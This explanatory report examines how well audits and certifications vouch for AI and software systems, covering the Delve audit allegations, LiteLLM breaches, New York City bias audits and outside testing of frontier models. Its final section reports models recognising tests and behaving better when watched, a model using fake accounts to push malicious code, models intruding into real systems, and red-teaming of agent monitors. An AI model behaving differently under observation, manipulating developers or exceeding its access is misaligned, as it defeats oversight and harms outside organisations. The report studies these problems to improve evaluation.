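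In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that they call the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and quarterly retesting, according to an opinion article by Schellman's chief executive (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). The combination makes sense because SOC 2 covers who can change an agent and AIUC-1 covers what the agent does. But the AICPA's name may give buyers more confidence in AIUC-1 than its short record justifies.

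| Document | A problem the auditor should find | A problem that can remain after a proper audit |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II report | Former employees can still log in | The hiring program ranks women lower |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Nobody assessed the program's risks | The vendor assessed the risk and accepted it |
| AIUC-1 certificate | The agent gives customer data to a stranger | An update after the latest test made the agent less safe |

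### The leaked Delve reports

The second column holds only if somebody did the audit. In 2026, a former customer of the startup Delve alleged that nobody had done the audits for hundreds of companies.

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023 after dropping out of MIT, and it reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Its software prepared companies for SOC 2 and similar audits. Dozens of firms sell such software. Before Delve was accused of fraud, Journal of Accountancy had reported accountants' worries that some of these software firms promised results in weeks or even hours and sent clients to small audit firms that signed reports in bulk. Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, said of some of the reports, "You just know it's a template."

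In late December 2025, someone anonymously emailed hundreds of Delve's customers to say that a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports was open to the public. The sender also claimed that Delve, rather than the auditors, was producing the reports. Kaushik told customers that the claims were false and their reports were valid, but he confirmed that human error had exposed a document with links to draft audit reports.

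The detailed accusations came in March, when a former customer using the pseudonym DeepDelver published the post *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026). DeepDelver analysed 494 leaked SOC 2 reports and alleged that the company had generated them from a template, including the parts that only an auditor may write.

DeepDelver found the same sentence about scanning devices in 493 of the 494 reports. This count has been misreported as 493 nearly identical reports, which is the most widely repeated figure. Two other stock sentences, one of them ungrammatical, appeared in 492 and 493 reports. All three come from the section where a company describes its own security. Shared wording there is weak evidence of fraud, because preparation software can legitimately supply standard text, but the descriptions gave buyers little information about any particular company.

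The auditor's sections are more troubling. The leak included 259 Type II reports, and DeepDelver found the same tests and results in all of them. In every one, the auditor reported being unable to test what happens to a customer's data when the customer leaves, because no customer had left during the audit period, typically three months. Even if each company independently had a 90 percent chance of losing no customers in that time, the chance that none of the 259 lost any would be about one in 700 billion.

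DeepDelver also found drafts that already contained the auditor's tests and conclusions, although the client had not yet supplied a company description, a diagram or a signature. Some spreadsheet rows filled with random letters had also produced reports. If the files are genuine, somebody wrote the conclusions before any auditor could have studied the evidence.

These were drafts, and an auditor could have rewritten them before signing. DeepDelver shows final reports from two companies that match the drafts except for a digital signature, and asserts that the others match too.

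The post also describes how DeepDelver's own company became a customer. Delve first asked for $15,000 and came down to $6,000, with an ISO 27001 information-security certificate and a penetration test included. The software offered ready-made board-meeting minutes and a risk assessment with ten standard risks. The company could publish a web page listing its security measures before it had worked on any of them.

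DeepDelver has a reason to blame Delve, because the company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate and kept quiet when the software gave its customers false answers. But these admissions are embarrassing, which makes that part of its account more believable.

Many of the company's customers accepted the SOC 2 report without reading it. Others protected themselves by asking for the evidence behind it, such as the penetration test or the latest risk assessment. The company lost several of these deals because it could not answer honestly.

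Few buyers could have spotted the template by reading a single report. SOC 2 reports are restricted documents, so each buyer sees only those of its own suppliers. A bank with several hundred software vendors could compare all their reports. It would need to ignore the standard wording that any audit firm reuses and look for identical test results, such as report after report stating that the company never lost a customer.

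### Delve's denial and the aftermath

On 20 March, Delve replied that it does not conduct audits or issue fake reports. It said that independent licensed auditors issue every final report and that customers can bring their own auditors, according to TechInformed. Inc. reports that Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. Four days later, Delve offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. In a video on 3 April, the founders said the posts mixed fabricated claims with screenshots taken out of context, and called them "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower".

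The template explanation is reasonable for the company descriptions, but it does not explain why unfinished drafts contained an auditor's conclusions. Delve's statement that outside auditors issued the final reports does not answer DeepDelver's main allegation, which is that audit firms signed the reports without checking.

Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory. Hills reports in *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* that Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, said the firm had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. Kocalar described the departure as "parting ways". Several well-known customers, including Lovable and Wispr Flow, said they were moving to competitors. Investors and customers can make such business decisions without establishing that fraud took place.

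WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* mentions a class action but gives few details, and a lawsuit is only an allegation. The press accounts from March and April report no ruling against Delve or its auditors by a court, a regulator or an accounting board.

The accounting profession can act against careless auditors. State boards of accountancy license the firms that sign SOC 2 reports. Before the scandal, Jeff Cook, a member of the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, said that people should report firms that ignore the standards. The AICPA was then considering a "SOC Quality Center", whose badge would help buyers recognise careful firms. The badge would be better evidence of a firm's care if someone repeated a random sample of each firm's tests, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat.

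The risk may fall on companies that relied on the reports. Some of Delve's customers handle Americans' health records, and the law on those records applies to them regardless of what an auditor signed.

### LiteLLM's certificates and two attacks

LiteLLM makes software that connects other programs to more than 100 AI models. In March 2026 it said on its website that it held a SOC 2 Type II report and an ISO 27001 certificate. According to TechInformed, TechCrunch reported that Delve had handled the certification.

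On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM's software, which stayed online for about 40 minutes, according to *Security Townhall Updates* by the company's founders (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). The malware collected passwords and keys from the computers it ran on. LiteLLM traced the attack to a compromised third-party security scanner that it used when preparing releases. The company had not specified which version of the scanner to use, and it kept release passwords where the scanner could reach them.

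SOC 2's criteria include the management of suppliers, so an auditor could have examined this weakness. Whether the auditor should have depends on the report's scope. The attack did not affect LiteLLM's cloud service, so if the report covered only that service, the failure was outside its scope. A developer who saw the certificates on LiteLLM's website might easily have assumed otherwise.

LiteLLM then started again with Vanta, another seller of compliance software, and an independent auditor. By September it had announced a new report in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*. On 21 October, LiteLLM's own release system built, signed and published another malicious version.

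The cause was a mistake five months earlier, in May, when LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. The company removed the file but never cancelled the key, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). The attacker used the key to steal three access tokens for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code, and then compromised the release, as two LiteLLM employees explain in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026). The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was trying stolen passwords for Amazon's cloud service.

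This evidence doesn't justify calling the new SOC 2 report a false pass, because LiteLLM's announcement doesn't give the audit period, the scope or the auditor's name. If the period included May and the scope included the release system, a careful auditor could have asked how the company dealt with leaked keys and found one that still worked. If the period ended in April, the auditor could not have known. Customers who used LiteLLM's private enterprise release were unaffected, so the audit may have covered only the part of the business that stayed secure.

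A customer reviewing LiteLLM in early October would still have found a recent report from an independent auditor, but would have had to read it to learn whether it covered the package their developers were installing.

After the March attack, LiteLLM also hired a security firm, Veria Labs, to examine its code, and it paid outsiders who reported serious flaws. LiteLLM published a list of the problems it had fixed, one of them critical, with the versions affected, and customers could respond by updating their software. This work did not prevent the October attack, because the attacker got in with the forgotten key.

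Both attacks involved ordinary computer security, which is the main subject of a SOC 2 report. No model misbehaved in either attack, so they provide no evidence about how well a certificate predicts a model's behavior.

### The case for accredited auditors

People who sell these audits can reasonably reply that, if DeepDelver is right, nobody did the audits in the Delve case, so it is no argument against audits that people actually carry out.

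Security controls are better suited to auditing than many other subjects. For example, whether a former employee can still log in has a definite answer, and a second auditor should get the same one. Software can also check this directly in the vendor's systems, so the auditor doesn't have to trust a screenshot. A security audit is therefore more like measuring pollution in Gujarat than judging whether a worker gave up her wages freely.

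Desai argues that credible assessments need independent, qualified assessors and a clear scope, and that auditors should disclose their business relationships and have others review their work. She concedes that customers might mistake a narrow favourable report for a broader endorsement. Schellman sells the services she recommends, but her criteria are sensible regardless.

Buyers can't easily tell a careful audit firm from a careless one. Delve also described its auditors as independent and licensed. Journal of Accountancy advises asking about the audit firm's size, its peer-review results and how it chose its samples. IANS suggests asking how many clients the firm audits a year and whether it has business ties to the supplier of the compliance software. A firm with five auditors and 1,000 clients a year could give each client about one working day of one auditor's time.

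IANS also recommends that companies pick five to ten controls at random and check that the evidence behind them exists. Buyers could ask their vendors to do the same. DeepDelver says that more than half of the security measures on the company's public page did not exist. If half are invented, a random check of five has about a 97 percent chance of finding at least one false measure, but the chance drops to about 10 percent if just one of 50 measures is false.

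### Would an insurer catch a false pass?

AIUC owns the AIUC-1 standard, authorises the auditors and arranges insurance for AI agents. The arrangement is attractive because an insurer could lose millions of dollars if a wrongly certified agent causes harm, which gives it a reason to want strict tests.

The strength of this incentive depends on who bears the loss. The firm that arranges a policy is often not the insurer that pays the claims, and it commonly earns a commission on each sale. Liability policies also usually last a year, cap the insurer's payments and exclude some kinds of harm.

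In this invented example, a vendor pays $30,000 for a policy that covers up to $1 million. The arranger takes a 20 percent commission, and any claim uses up the full amount.

| What the vendor is selling | Chance of a claim | Insurer's average result | Arranger's commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sound agent | 1% | $14,000 gain | $6,000 |
| An agent that leaks customers' data | 5% | $26,000 loss | $6,000 |
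| A hiring program with a bias nobody notices | 1% | $14,000 gain | $6,000 |

The insurer wants the audit to catch the leaking agent. The arranger earns the same from all three products, unless it shares in the losses or the insurer stops working with it after too many claims. An arranger that also owns the standard has another reason to be lenient, because it has fewer customers to insure if many vendors fail the test. AIUC's incentives therefore depend on how much of a loss it would bear, which buyers should ask about.

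Software vendors' contracts often cap their liability to a customer at about a year's fees. If the bank pays $50,000 a year under such a contract, the vendor's insurer may owe little more than that, even if a faulty agent costs the bank $5 million. An insurer may also be able to refuse a claim if the vendor gave false answers when it applied for coverage, so the insurer may not lose money on a vendor that deceived the auditor.

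A buyer can still learn something from the details of a policy. An insurer that offers $20 million of cover for a particular agent at a low price is risking its own money on the agent's behaviour, while one that offers $100,000 is risking very little. The buyer should ask for the limit, the exclusions and the insurer's name, and check whether the price depends on the test results.

Insurance probably works best for harm that somebody notices and can put a price on, such as an unauthorised refund or a data leak. It is much weaker against a biased hiring program. A woman who never learns why the program rejected her won't make a claim, so the insurer has no financial reason to look for the bias.

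## Audits for bias in hiring software and other decision systems

A bias audit tests whether a system treats groups unequally, which a security report and an insurer can both miss. In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction to make employers buy such audits. Its law, Local Law 144, is the closest thing to a field test of compulsory AI audits, and researchers and state officials have checked how it works in practice.

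### What the law requires

Local Law 144 applies to employers in New York City that use certain kinds of software to screen job applicants or choose employees for promotion. Every year, an independent auditor must test the software for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the software. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

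The auditor calculates a selection rate for each group, then divides it by the rate of the most successful group to get an impact ratio. If the software moves 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women to the next stage, the impact ratio for women is

30% / 40% = 0.75

US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is only a rough guide, and the number of applicants matters. If three of 10 women and four of 10 men are selected, the ratio is also 0.75, but that gap could easily be due to chance.

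The law does not set a minimum ratio. An employer with a ratio of 0.75 may keep using the software as long as it publishes the figure, although rejected applicants can still sue under other discrimination laws. Supporters expected applicants to avoid employers with biased software, which would push employers to demand better products from vendors.

When software scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median, which may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. If 100 men and 100 women apply and half of each group scores above the median, the published ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 15 men and five women, the ratio for getting an interview is 0.33. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, add that the rules don't specify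 whether the auditor should examine the software alone or the whole hiring process.

### What a missing audit means

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for employers' bias audits as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates. Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that 18 of the 391 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Even among the 267 advertising jobs in New York, only 14 had posted an audit. The count of notices may be too low because employers can email them after someone applies.

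These figures don't show that 95 percent of employers broke the law, because the law covers software only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether its use of the software meets this definition. Two employers could use the same program, and one could lawfully skip the audit because its recruiters give slightly more weight to the interview than to the program's output. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

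A missing audit can therefore mean that the employer doesn't use such software, considers itself exempt, is breaking the law, or got a bad result and kept it private. Applicants and researchers can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

Some employers do hide results. Several auditors told interviewers that clients had paid for an audit of software the law covered and then declined to post the results. Employers have a reason to withhold a low ratio, because a rejected applicant's lawyer can use it as evidence and a discrimination suit can cost far more than the fine. Wright and colleagues found that one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the software in New York. Sangiorgi and Spatt's model of hidden credit ratings predicts this kind of withholding.

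Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some other employers had shied away from hiring software because of the law, even though nobody was enforcing it. Avoiding the software helps applicants only if the recruiters who replace it are less biased, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit recruiters.

### What the published audits contain

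In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every audit published under the law up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports after hundreds of hours of searching. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, but the team published its data and code so that others could check the analysis.

In 53 percent of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. The Cornell study had found only nine ratios below 0.8 out of 386. The difference is smaller than it looks, because each audit contains many ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to count toward the 53 percent. The larger collection shows that some employers publish unflattering numbers, but not how common bias is in hiring software generally, because the employers that published may differ from those that didn't.

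Many of the ratios are also less certain than they appear. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor didn't know the sex or race of some applicants and left those applicants out. In an invented example, the software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and another 50 applicants haven't stated their sex.

| The 50 applicants of unknown sex | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|
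| Left out, as in a published audit | 40 of 100 | 0.80 |
| All women, all rejected | 40 of 150 | 0.53 |
| All women, all selected | 90 of 150 | 1.20 |

Gerchick and colleagues calculated that, in this kind of worst case, 70 percent of the ratios could really be below 0.8. The worst case is unlikely because all the missing applicants would have to belong to one group. If they were spread across groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, 28 percent of the ratios would be below 0.8.

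The law also lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. In the reports from the Cornell study, employers omitted a fifth of the impact ratios for this reason, mostly those for indigenous groups. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also say the law has problems with demographic inclusiveness and data reliability. They work for Eticas, an auditing firm that built software to automate these audits.

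Some audits hardly examined the software. In 16 percent of the reports Gerchick and colleagues collected, the auditor used test data instead of records of real applicants, and in at least one of these, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores don't depend on who the applicant is, so that audit could not have found bias in the software.

An employer may also publish an audit based largely on other companies' applicants. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that appeared to share some of the same underlying results. A JetBlue applicant can't tell how much of the data came from JetBlue. This matters because each employer can set its own cut-off score, and a tool that looks fair at one cut-off may not at another.

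### How auditors got their data

Two research organisations, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Data & Society, interviewed about 15 people who offered audits under the law or knew how the city had drafted it. In *Code & conduct*, Groves (2024) reports that auditors saw access to data as their greatest obstacle. The employer has to commission the audit, but the vendor often holds the data and has no duty under the law to hand it over.

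The data auditors did get was sometimes poor. One client had no record of its applicants' sex and assumed that half were women, because about half the population is. Some auditors guessed ethnicity from people's names, although the city's rules prohibit this. One auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could easily get excellent results by choosing which rows of a client's records to use. The auditor denied doing this, but readers of the published summary could not tell if an auditor had.

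Interviewees also said that the law gave auditors a standard test and that some companies adopted wider safeguards they might otherwise have skipped. Groves still concludes that the law "resoundingly failed" to create a robust auditing system that made hiring fairer. Many of the interviewees sell audits and would gain from a stricter law, so their complaints about its scope deserve some caution. Their admissions about bad data are more credible because they reflect poorly on their own trade.

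### Checking the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law in its first two years. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had examined the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. This second check resembled Gujarat's back-checks, but it tested the regulator instead of the auditors. The department had a workbook for such reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but it used neither.

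Otherwise, the department waited for complaints. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, and 75 percent never reached the department.

The department accepted most of the recommendations and promised staff training and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the software. Since then, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has become its commissioner. The department also has more money, more staff and a division for research and analytics, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). WilmerHale expects tougher enforcement, including on algorithmic decisions, but law firms have a commercial interest in such warnings. Fines under Local Law 144 would be stronger evidence of tougher enforcement, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action as of their 2025 paper. New York City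 Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees. These changes leave in place the definition that lets employers decide whether Local Law 144 covers them.

A shift in federal policy could also affect what employers publish. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) mentions a June 2026 federal memo arguing that enforcement based on unequal outcomes contradicts the main federal law against job discrimination. If federal agencies follow the memo, publishing a ratio of 0.75 will be less risky for employers, but they will also have less reason to fix the software. Illinois has gone further than New York City by prohibiting discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

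### Audits that companies advertise or withhold

Companies also commission bias audits voluntarily. Critics worry about "audit washing", using an audit to make a product look more trustworthy than the evidence justifies. The best-known example is HireVue, which announced in January 2021 that an audit by a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil had found that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Alex Engler, a Brookings Institution researcher who read the report, objected that it covered only one narrow use of the product. It left out facial analysis, the feature that had drawn the most criticism.

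HireVue was dropping facial analysis from new assessments, so omitting it from the audit made some sense for future customers. But readers of the publicity had little reason to suspect the omission, and the nondisclosure agreement that Raji and colleagues describe made it harder to discover.

Compulsory audits can serve the same purpose. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor that marked tools as having "passed". The law has no pass mark, and in some of these audits the auditor lacked demographic data for most applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor had marked a tool as failed. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but a table of impact ratios cannot establish that.

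A company can also keep an alarming audit to itself. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (July 2026), Galdon Clavell and Magaard of Eticas discuss audits they carried out in Latin America, comparing a report that became public with a more alarming one that did not.

The public report covered Robot Laura, a program that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient is likely to deteriorate. Among patients aged 18 to 39, its warnings were correct for 68 percent of the men and 39 percent of the women. The program also missed deterioration more often in younger women. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned the audit and chose to publish it.

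The unpublished report, from March 2020, covered a government system that scores 3.9 million children for risk. The system's developers advertised a score of 0.94 out of 1 for how well it ranked children. But at the threshold that triggered an alert, it missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities separated from their families. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although the developers had left that age group out of its training data. The institutions that commissioned the audit never released it, and the auditors don't know whether anyone acted on it. A third Eticas audit, of a national system that matched job seekers to vacancies, also remains unpublished.

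Outsiders can't verify Eticas's account of reports they can't read, and Eticas earns money from audits. The two decisions show how the public record can look better than the auditors' own files, but they came from different projects, so they don't show a single client picking its favourite result.

### The people who sell these audits

Buyers also have trouble judging the auditors. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), the first broad survey of the field, catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved or was relevant to algorithmic audits. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, only 37 percent of the practitioners it surveyed had taken part in an algorithmic audit.

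The market has grown since the earlier survey. A British government study from 2024 found 524 firms selling AI assurance in the United Kingdom, 84 of them specialists. The two surveys counted different things, so their numbers can't be used to work out how fast the market grew, and they don't measure how good the auditors are. Local Law 144 requires auditors to be independent but not licensed, which gives employers plenty of freedom to shop for a lenient one.

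### Outside audits that changed a product

In 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru ran an uncommissioned test of face classification programs and named the companies behind them, IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese maker of Face++. All three companies released new versions. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test, the three programs' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Amazon's program, which the original audit had not covered, misclassified 31 percent of darker-skinned women. The comparison was not randomised, but it suggests that naming the companies helped reduce errors.

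The researchers chose the question and decided to publish, so no client could narrow the audit or suppress its results. They could also test the programs through the same interfaces customers used, without asking the vendors for data. The companies had a commercial reason to respond, because a more accurate program is easier to sell. By contrast, an employer that publishes a low impact ratio may have to press its vendor for a fix, and the published figure gives potential plaintiffs some evidence in the meantime.

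The improvement may also have been narrower than it looked. The second test used the same set of faces as the first, and a vendor can tune its product to a well-known test, much as a factory can improve the things an auditor counts. In later audits of commercial face-analysis services in India, which Galdon Clavell and Magaard summarise, accuracy fell sharply on Indian faces.

Most outside audits have less effect. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with work by journalists, regulators and campaigners, and found that only some led to accountability. Auditors without a contract with the company struggle to get information and risk retaliation from it. Amnesty International, for example, abandoned its audit of a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana because it could not get access.

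A court can overcome that obstacle. In 2022, after two civil society groups challenged the facial recognition system that Buenos Aires used to find fugitives, court-ordered technical examinations found searches for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list. The law restricted the system to that list, and the court declared the system unconstitutional.

Outsiders can also test some hiring software without a court order. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) draws lessons for AI from older audit studies, in which researchers sent employers matched applications that differed only in a detail such as a name suggesting the applicant's race. If testers sent 200 applications from each group and the true selection rates were 30 and 40 percent, chance would typically shift the measured gap by about five percentage points, so a measured gap of 10 points would be fairly strong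 evidence of bias. The method needs many comparable vacancies, wastes some recruiters' time and may break a website's terms of use, but the employer can't choose the applications or withhold the result.

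## Outside testing of the most capable AI models

Many questions about frontier models can't be answered from outside the company, whereas anyone can test an employer's hiring software by sending it matched applications. A government may want to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon, or whether it would sabotage its developer's work if it had the chance. Much of the evidence exists only inside the company, and some models never go on sale. Developers therefore give a few outside evaluators access, on terms they negotiate contract by contract. METR, a California nonprofit, has worked this way with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

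### From contract to published summary

In September 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Their agreement was unpaid and covered only whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could query the model for 10 business days. It ran five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. Anthropic printed it in the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks.

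METR said it had not checked Opus 5.5 against any threshold in Anthropic's policies. It also had not assessed the model's alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the goals its developer intends. A buyer who hears that METR evaluated the model could easily assume it had done both.

What an evaluator can find out depends on what the developer lets it see.

| What the evaluator gets | What it can check | What it can still miss |
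|---|---|---|
| Answers to its queries | What the model can do in the evaluator's tasks | Why the model answered as it did |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether the model mentions a test, a shortcut or a plan | Anything the model doesn't write down |
| The weights, the numbers that determine its responses | Activity inside the model while it answers | Patterns that nobody can yet interpret |
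| Company documents and interviews | Whether the developer's account matches its records | Problems that staff never recorded or mentioned |
| A desk and internal tools | How staff use and monitor the model day to day | Work the company keeps out of those tools |

METR has had most of these kinds of access at different times. Four companies took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents working inside those companies. METR tested internal models, read their written reasoning and saw non-public evidence. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. In another exercise, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. A METR employee and a colleague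 from Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. METR reports that both exercises exposed new vulnerabilities.

The closest access outside testers have had so far began in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team of six would get company laptops, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk staff. The company compared the team to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic gave up the right to veto what the team publishes, but it can redact information in narrow categories set in advance. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

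### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) appeared in August and covered the company's models up to 15 July. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. The company argues that its models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that the misbehaviour it knows about would do little harm, and that severe misbehaviour throughout a model would be very unlikely to escape notice. It adds that its safeguards would probably limit the damage if something did go wrong.

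Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report, before the employee-like access, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. The reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions.

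The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

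A model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe whatever its goals, but its successor may be able to carry one out. The main reason for the "low" rating therefore gets weaker each time Anthropic improves its models. Someone who read only the review's rating would miss this.

The reviewers were also not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk. Assessors rarely admit this, and it limits how much their agreement with the company tells us about the risk. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the risk is high, and that reviewers call a low risk "low" 95 percent of the time but also call a high risk "low" 60 percent of the time. If they agree with the company that the risk is low, the chance that it is high falls only to about 7 percent. If they called a high risk "low" just 10 percent of the time, their agreement would reduce that chance to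 about 1 percent. Nobody knows the real figures for a review of this kind.

Still, the criticism was published even though Anthropic could have suppressed it, whereas the Myanmar auditor's 20 findings were reduced to nine. METR (2026) had also been blunt in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's earlier claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR objected to the survey's size and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests. In both reviews, METR accepted the company's rating but rejected much of the case for it, which a simple pass or fail would not have shown.

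Two published criticisms can't show that a developer would allow every criticism, because a vetoed review might never become public.

METR saw much more information for its next pieces of work, published in November. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it used a private version of the report and extensive other company data. METR again agreed that the risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

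Readers can check little of this outside testing. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing, but it warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Redaction does the most damage in such cases, because another expert might have read the same material differently.

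In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally, had argued against relying on this kind of private judgement. She writes that companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise for anyone to verify, and that evaluators should behave more like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other researchers would still have to trust that METR was not lying, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence meant. Rival developers could also learn from one another's safety methods.

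Anthropic's reply, in effect, is that some evidence would help attackers or competitors, so trusted outsiders should read it on everyone else's behalf. Both positions are reasonable, and they conflict most over the most useful evidence. Letting a second evaluator read the unredacted material and publish whether it reached the same conclusion could ease that conflict.

### Tests that a model can recognise

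In early 2026 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Its preliminary tests had found no flagrant misbehaviour. But according to the model's system card, the model remarked very often that it seemed to be in a test, so Apollo thought the results were little evidence either way, and better tests would have taken much longer to build.

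METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model and also warned that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment results. In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

A little algebra shows why this can ruin a measurement. Let a be the share of tests that a model recognises, and suppose it always behaves well in those. In the other tests it misbehaves at its normal rate, f. The evaluator then observes misbehaviour in a fraction

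m = (1 − a) × f

of all tests. Suppose the evaluator observes 2 percent.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Its normal rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 80% | 10% |
| 95% | 40% |

A new model can misbehave in fewer tests than last year's without having improved, if it recognises more of them as tests. Suppose last year's model recognised no tests and misbehaved in 10 percent of them, while the new one recognises 80 percent and misbehaves in 2 percent. If the new model misbehaves only in tests it doesn't recognise, it misbehaves in 10 percent of those, the same rate as last year's model.

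Evaluators can estimate a, the share of tests a model recognises, by counting how often it writes that it suspects a test. This count gives only a minimum, since a model might recognise a test without writing so. If a model writes about its suspicion in 30 percent of tests but recognises 80 percent, the evaluator would estimate its normal rate at about 3 percent when the true rate is 10 percent.

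Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, disagree about why newer models behaved better in testing. During an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. The newer models may have been better trained, or they may have detected that they were being tested. Test scores alone can't settle this, but records of ordinary use might.

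A model that believes it is in a test doesn't always behave better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems, all during security tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the partner's test environment left it connected to the internet. A model may attack a real company's computer more freely if it believes the computer is part of a simulation.

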